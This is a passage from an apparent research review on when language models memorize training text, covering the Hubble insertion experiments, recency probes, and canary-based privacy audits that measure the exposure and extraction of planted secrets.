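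A verbatim copy of the query can have less influence than a related document if the model read the copy during a part of training when documents had little influence. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for three passes and used one training passage, about a military video game, as the query. After the first pass, the highest-ranked document was a passage about the history of war. The copy ranked first only after the second pass. The researchers attribute this to the model having read the copy during the low-influence part of the first pass. A fact tracing benchmark would count the first ranking as an error, though it may correctly describe what influenced the model.

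### Corpus dilution in Hubble

The most direct evidence on timing comes from Hubble, a set of models that Wei and colleagues released in October 2025. Its eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two conditions (with and without inserted texts). The inserted texts include passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, benchmark questions with their answers, one sentence from each of many paraphrase pairs, and personal information.

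A program places each inserted text between two ordinary documents and marks its start and end as it would for any other document. The one small difference is that the program never splits an inserted text across training sequences, though it often splits ordinary documents.

Both corpora received the same insertions, so only the amount of surrounding text changed. Each batch contained about 17 inserted texts in the smaller corpus and 3.4 in the larger one. For a text inserted 256 times, the average gap between copies was about 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus and 2 billion in the larger. On nearly all tests, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus needed more copies of a text to memorize it equally well. Cui and colleagues had seen the same dilution effect on a much smaller scale.

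Dilution and recency are related. If the model reads a text once, at a random point, an average of 50 billion tokens of other text follow it in the smaller corpus and 250 billion in the larger one. Dilution therefore gives the model longer to forget both between copies and after the last one, and the core models do not separate these effects.

Wei and colleagues also measured how well a model's loss separates inserted texts from similar texts that they left out. Each score below is the probability that a random inserted text has a lower loss than a random left-out text, so 0.50 is chance. All four columns are for models trained on 500 billion tokens.

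| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Exam questions, 1B model | Exam questions, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On book passages, the smaller model needed 64 copies to match the score the larger model reached with 16. A single copy had almost no effect on either model. In a corpus of this size, 16 copies means one every 31 billion tokens, far less often than any fine-tuning experiment repeats its facts.

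Two other results are relevant to whether injected text behaves like natural text. The researchers expected models to memorize passages from popular books more easily, because the web discusses those books more. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no noticeable difference, and the 8-billion-parameter model showed only a slight one. In a separate run, they inserted reworded versions of the exam questions instead of exact copies. The models scored at chance on the originals, so memorizing a question had not taught them a fact they could use in another form.

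The researchers also trained three models, each with only one category of inserted text. Each model matched the full model on the tests for its category, so the categories seem not to have interfered with one another.

### Insertions in set windows

To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Two received inserted texts only in one half of the run, and four received them only in one quarter. The learning rate rose to 0.0004 over the first 5% of training and then fell along a cosine curve to 0.00004. The schedule gives the average learning rate in each window:

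| Insertion window | Average learning rate | Average gap between 256 copies | Training text after the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.00035 | 98 million tokens | 75 billion tokens |
| Second quarter | 0.00030 | 98 million | 50 billion |
| Third quarter | 0.00016 | 98 million | 25 billion |
| Last quarter | 0.00006 | 98 million | None |
| First half | 0.00033 | 195 million | 50 billion |
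| Second half | 0.00011 | 195 million | None |
| Whole run (the core design) | 0.00022 | 390 million | None |

The final model had not memorized texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. It memorized more texts when the copies appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. Wei and colleagues report these results as curves, without a table of scores for each window. Checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps show how the difference arises. Memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while copies were still being inserted, peaked after the last one, and then decayed.

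The learning rate was almost six times higher in the first quarter than in the last, yet the model retained the last quarter's texts best, so forgetting outweighed step size. If the gradients of texts from both quarters matched a query equally well, TracIn would score the first quarter's texts about six times higher, although the final model no longer retains them. A score from the final checkpoint would be the same for both groups.

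Part of the last quarter's advantage over the core design may come from spacing, since its copies were four times closer together. Spacing cannot explain the difference between the first and last quarters, which had the same spacing. The experiment used only the smaller model size, and larger models may forget more slowly. The first quarter lasted 12,000 steps, which is too long to test the other two studies' suggestion that the first few hundred steps are special.

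Wei and colleagues conclude that developers can reduce the risk of memorization by placing sensitive text early in training. Their result also points to a problem with tests of fact tracing that inject facts by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning resembles an insertion window placed after the last quarter, and because no training follows it, the injected fact is in the best possible position to be remembered. A test on the first quarter's texts would better match the case of a rare natural fact that the model saw early and never again, but the model might not have retained anything to trace.

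### A trace of recency in the model's activations

A model's activations also carry information about when it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one after another. They replaced each person's name with a random string so that the model could not use what it had learned in pretraining. They then asked the model new questions about these people and recorded its activations.

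The researchers averaged the activations for each of the six sets and plotted the averages, which fell almost on a straight line in the order of training. A probe could tell whether a person came from the first or the last set with about 90% accuracy (chance is 50%) on people not used to train it. The model could also learn to report which training stage a person came from, with about 80% accuracy on people held out of that training.

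The signal mostly tracks the latest exposure. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an earlier set again, that set moved to the "recent" end of the line. Sets the model had never seen lay at the other end. A set trained for 15 passes instead of five also moved further towards the recent end. Simple differences in loss, confidence or activation size did not explain the pattern. After 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, the probe was still right about 63% of the time.

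This suggests that a probe might separate injected facts from natural ones by how recently the model learned them, although the study compared only sets of injected facts. If so, a probe meant to detect whether a model believes an injected fact could instead be detecting that the model learned it recently. Slocum and colleagues partly guarded against this in their harder test by implanting true facts alongside the false ones, so that a probe could not succeed by recency alone.

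The training design can also prevent the signal from forming. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on all six sets mixed together from the start, the probes did no better than chance. Injected documents spread throughout pretraining, as in Hubble's core models, should therefore not share a signal that marks them as the most recent.

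## Canaries in privacy audits and real sensitive data

Privacy researchers were injecting invented text into training data several years before Akyürek and colleagues proposed novel fact injection. They worry that a model may reveal personal details from its training data. To test this, they insert a made-up secret, called a canary, into the data, train the model and measure how much of the secret they can recover. Because the purpose of an audit is to protect real records, these researchers, like those who study fact tracing, face the question of whether results from invented text apply to real data.

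### Ranking a secret among its alternatives

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the canary test in *The Secret Sharer*. The auditor picks a format with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills the blanks at random and adds the sentence to the training data one or more times. After training, the auditor uses the model to score every sentence that the blanks could have produced and sorts them by likelihood. The canary's rank is its position in this list. If $R$ is the set of possible secrets, its exposure is

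$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

Exposure measures how much the model helps someone guess the secret. Without the model, an attacker needs about $|R|/2$ guesses on average. With it, the attacker can work down the sorted list and needs as many guesses as the canary's rank. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the first number to the second is the exposure minus one, and Carlini and colleagues drop the constant. Each extra unit of exposure halves the number of guesses needed with the model.

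Nine digits allow a billion secrets, and $\log_2 10^9$ is 29.9.

| Rank of the canary | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |

The researchers tried this with a model of about 600,000 parameters, which they trained on 5 megabytes of financial news plus the sentence "The random number is 281265017". The canary ranked first among the billion candidates. The model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked candidate, which differed by one digit.

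A model that has learned nothing about a canary typically gives it an exposure of about 1. As with the control statements about the Heritage Pie, comparing the canary with alternatives removes the effect of how natural the sentence sounds. For longer secrets, auditors cannot score every alternative, so they estimate the rank from a random sample. The highest possible exposure depends on the number of alternatives, so values from different formats are not comparable.

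A secret can have high exposure even if the model does not produce it when prompted. In the experiment above, the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the canary began with 2. An ordinary user would probably not have found the number, but an attacker who searched systematically could have.

### Worst cases and typical cases

An audit can aim to bound how badly the most vulnerable record might leak, or to estimate how much typical records leak. Carlini and colleagues recommend canaries that are very different from the training data for the worst case and canaries that resemble it for the average case.

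A random number makes a good canary for a worst-case audit because a model can predict it only by memorizing it. If the canary does not leak, the auditor can be more confident that ordinary records don't either. The canary does not have to be representative of real records, as long as it is at least as easy to recover as any of them.

The same canary gives a poor estimate of typical leakage. If an attacker can recover 60% of the canaries but only 2% of a company's customer records, the audit correctly shows that the model can leak, but it overstates the customers' risk 30-fold. An unusual canary can also be harder to memorize than real records, in which case the audit understates the risk and fails at both aims.

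Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish sentences in emails. They inserted sequences of random words between 1 and 10,000 times into a training run of about a billion sequences. Even with 10,000 copies, a canary's exposure reached only 10. This places it in the top thousandth of its alternatives, which is far too low to recover it. The result is reassuring about rare, arbitrary phrases, but it is weaker evidence about details that many emails repeat in a predictable place, such as a phone number in a signature.

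### Copying a secret and recalling it

Researchers at OpenAI found that a model can produce a secret many times during training and still be unable to recall it (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026, *Unmasking the Secret Code*). They studied fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and replies, where the loss covers only the reply. Each canary is a record, such as a customer's query to a bank, with an assigned code. The reply always contains the code, while the prompt shows it, shows a transformed version of it, or hides it. After training, the researchers hid the code from the prompt in every condition and measured its exposure.

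| Model and material | Highest possible exposure | Code shown in training prompts | Code hidden from training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, bank queries | 13.29 | Below 1.2 after 64 appearances | 13.29 by 16 appearances |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 14.29 | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 by 4 appearances |

The models that trained with visible codes learned to copy them. When the researchers put a different code in the prompt, the first model always gave the new code and the second did so 91% of the time. One likely reason is saturation, meaning that once a model can copy a code, training does little to connect that code to the rest of the record.

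Transformed codes gave results in between. In one experiment with four appearances per canary, the screenshot showed the code in a form that the model had to convert. Median exposure was between 1.2 and 1.9 with blocks of characters reversed, 3.05 with each character shifted by four places, and up to 8.76 with both changes, compared with 14.29 when the code was hidden. The model generally memorized a code more when it was harder to work out from the prompt.

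Real fine-tuning data contains both visible and hidden secrets. A phone number that a customer types and the assistant repeats is like a visible code, while a number that appears only in the reply is like a hidden one. An audit that uses only one kind could badly misjudge the other. The distinction may also matter in pretraining, where the model predicts every token. The first mention of a fact in a document would be like a hidden code, and a later mention could be copied from the first.

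### Timing and the other canaries

Schwarzschild and colleagues also moved the canaries to different parts of training. These are the median exposures for GPT-OSS-20B, with codes hidden in training and eight appearances per canary:

| Where the canary appeared | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

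With a constant learning rate, the latest canaries were the most exposed, which is consistent with forgetting. With a falling rate, the order reversed, probably because the model learned little from the small final steps. All four vision-language models in the study showed the same reversal. Hubble's learning rate also fell, but its model memorized the latest text best, perhaps because the rate never dropped below a tenth of its peak and the text appeared many more times.

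Among canaries that appeared twice in the Qwen model's training, a gap of 125 steps between appearances also led to higher exposure than a gap of 16, even when the final appearance fell in the same part of training.

Canaries affect one another, which is the most awkward result for auditors. In GPT-OSS-20B, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary in the run appeared four times, but 13.29, the maximum, when the run mixed canaries with different numbers of appearances. In the Qwen model, adding canaries that appeared 8 and 16 times raised the exposure of canaries that appeared once from 4.11 to 6.99.

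Schwarzschild and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The additional canaries may teach the model a general skill for recalling codes from records, much as the celebrities' biographies seemed to do in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. If so, an audit with many canaries could make each canary look more vulnerable than a single real secret. Wei and colleagues saw no such interference in Hubble, but their insertions made up a far smaller share of the training data.

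### From plausible emails to random tokens

Auditors also have to decide how strange a canary should be. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, varied this gradually. They prompted Gemma 3, a Google model, to write internal emails for an energy company and changed the sampling temperature $T$. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, it picks that token with probability

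$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A token whose score is 4 points higher than another's is 55 times as likely at $T = 1$, 7.4 times as likely at $T = 2$ and 3.8 times as likely at $T = 3$. As the temperature rises without limit, all tokens become equally likely. At $T = 0.8$, the canaries read like business emails. At $T = 2$, they begin sensibly and then become ungrammatical, and at $T = 3$, they are mostly fragments in many scripts.

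The researchers fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on about 466,000 emails from Enron, an energy company whose correspondence became public during a federal investigation. For each type of canary, they inserted 3,000 and kept another 3,000 out of training. They then ran two attacks, membership inference and reconstruction. In membership inference, they used how much fine-tuning raised each canary's likelihood to guess whether it was in the training data. In reconstruction, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and checked whether it produced the next ten.

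High temperatures made membership easiest to detect, but temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 made reconstruction easiest. Random tokens, which might seem the obvious worst case, were hard to detect with fewer than 30 copies. The best temperature also depended on the fine-tuning method. In a 1-billion-parameter model, Mitchell and colleagues varied the rank of LoRA, which sets how many parameters it adds:

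| Fine-tuning method | Temperature that made membership easiest to detect |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 1.5 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 2.0 |
| All parameters | Every temperature above 1 reached the maximum, as did random tokens |

A model with little capacity to change seems unable to memorize very strange text, so a canary can be too strange to reveal the worst case in an audit. The researchers also tested training with slight differential privacy, which limits the effect of each example's gradient and adds random noise. With one copy of each canary, only the generated emails leaked more than the researchers' threshold for concern, which corresponds to an attack that catches 75% of the inserted canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of the others. An auditor who used only the older types of canary would have missed this leakage.

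### Token type, length and repetition

Bordt and Pawelczyk compared types of canary in one of the ten experiments that shared their pretraining run. They added tokens to the ends of conversations from a dialogue dataset. The tokens were rare, were assigned low probability by an existing model, or were drawn at random. Each canary had 1, 8 or 32 tokens, and each conversation appeared 1, 4 or 16 times.

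Rare tokens leaked the most, followed by unlikely tokens and then random ones. Leakage of rare tokens tended to grow with length, and it doubled when the conversation appeared 16 times instead of once. The other types leaked substantially only at 16 appearances. Each rare token was shared by all 4,000 conversations in its condition, so it marks a group of records, unlike a phone number, which is a secret about one person.

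The best canary also depends on what an attacker can access. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on film reviews or news items and used it to generate similar text. When the attacker could query the model, canaries became steadily easier to detect as their perplexity rose, up to the level of random tokens. When the attacker had only the generated text, detection at first improved with perplexity and then fell towards chance, because the model had memorized the strange text but was unlikely to reproduce it in an ordinary review.

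A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as easy to detect from the generated text as from the model. Canaries with ordinary beginnings and strange endings often worked better than uniformly strange ones with the same overall perplexity. On film reviews, the probability that a random inserted canary scored higher than a random left-out one rose from 0.67 to 0.76.

The decline at high perplexity may be partly due to a weak attack, which counted pairs of neighbouring words in the generated text. Mitchell and colleagues instead trained a second model on that text and audited the second model. With this attack, strange canaries, sampled at temperatures of 2 and above, leaked the most through the text, although completely random tokens still leaked the least.

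### Email addresses and phone numbers

Random codes and strange emails differ in form from the details that people want to protect. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) instead used 800 email addresses and phone numbers from AI4Privacy, a dataset of text containing personal information. They assigned each one to appear 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times in the fine-tuning data. They then gave the model the text that came before each detail and checked whether the model produced it.

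Results varied greatly among four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. With ten copies, Gemma 2 revealed 88% of the details and Llama 3.2 revealed 64%, while Gemma 3 revealed almost none. Gemma 3 reached 62% at 50 copies. VaultGemma, whose developers pretrained it with differential privacy, reached 46%. Because each frequency had a different set of details, the researchers also tested the same 50 details at several frequencies in Gemma 2. Extraction rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten, so repetition caused most of the increase.

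Exposure was only a moderate guide to which details the models revealed. In 69% of comparisons pooled over the four models, a detail that the researchers extracted had higher exposure than one they could not extract, where chance is 50%. An audit that reports exposure alone may therefore point to the wrong records.

In these canaries, as in the OpenAI study's hidden codes, the prompt stops just before the detail. Most of the other personal information in the fine-tuning data came from a task in which the model had to list the personal details in a passage. The prompt in that task contained the answer, so the model may have memorized far less of this information. If so, the canaries' extraction rates overstate the risk to the ordinary examples in the same dataset.

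### Comparisons with real records

Carlini and colleagues extracted credit card numbers from a model they had trained on Enron's emails. This is direct evidence that naturally occurring sensitive data can leak, but a few successful extractions do not show how often such data leaks compared with canaries.

Other experiments compare canaries with ordinary text. Bordt and Pawelczyk could detect rare-token canaries that appeared only once in pretraining, but a standard loss-based test found no signal for ordinary conversations that appeared once. Meeus and colleagues compared generated canaries with real film reviews, using 12 copies of each. An attacker with access to the model detected the canaries more reliably (a score of 0.999, compared with 0.911 for the reviews), while an attacker with only text generated by the model detected the reviews more reliably (0.741, compared with 0.620 for the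 canaries). The reviews were shorter, at 30 words compared with 50, and neither kind of text was sensitive.

The closest comparison uses Enron emails that Mitchell and colleagues held out from the main training set and then planted as canaries. In the results below, every canary appeared ten times, and the attacker has only text generated by the fine-tuned model. The separation is roughly the distance, in standard deviations, between the scores of inserted and left-out canaries.

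| Canary | Separation | Inserted canaries detected at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.61 | 2.4% |
| Real Enron emails | 1.45 | 12.3% |
| Generated emails, temperature 0.8 | 1.87 | 17.2% |
| Generated emails, temperature 2 | 2.50 | 32.7% |

An audit with random tokens would have understated the leakage of real emails, which could lead a company to release unsafe data. Generated emails would have overstated the leakage, but that error is acceptable in a worst-case audit.

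Even this comparison is only moderately strong evidence about natural leakage. The emails were real, but the researchers chose to include each one ten times verbatim. They also excluded emails that opened much like others, although near-copies are common in real correspondence. The attack tests whether an email was in the training data, which is easier than recovering a phone number from that email.

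Schwarzschild and colleagues say that their results do not measure the risk of extracting natural private records. They consider codes a reasonable stand-in for social security numbers or addresses, but a much weaker one for abstract facts about a person. A stronger comparison would be to count how often each real phone number appears in a corpus, plant invented numbers in similar emails at the same frequencies, and try to extract both from the same model.
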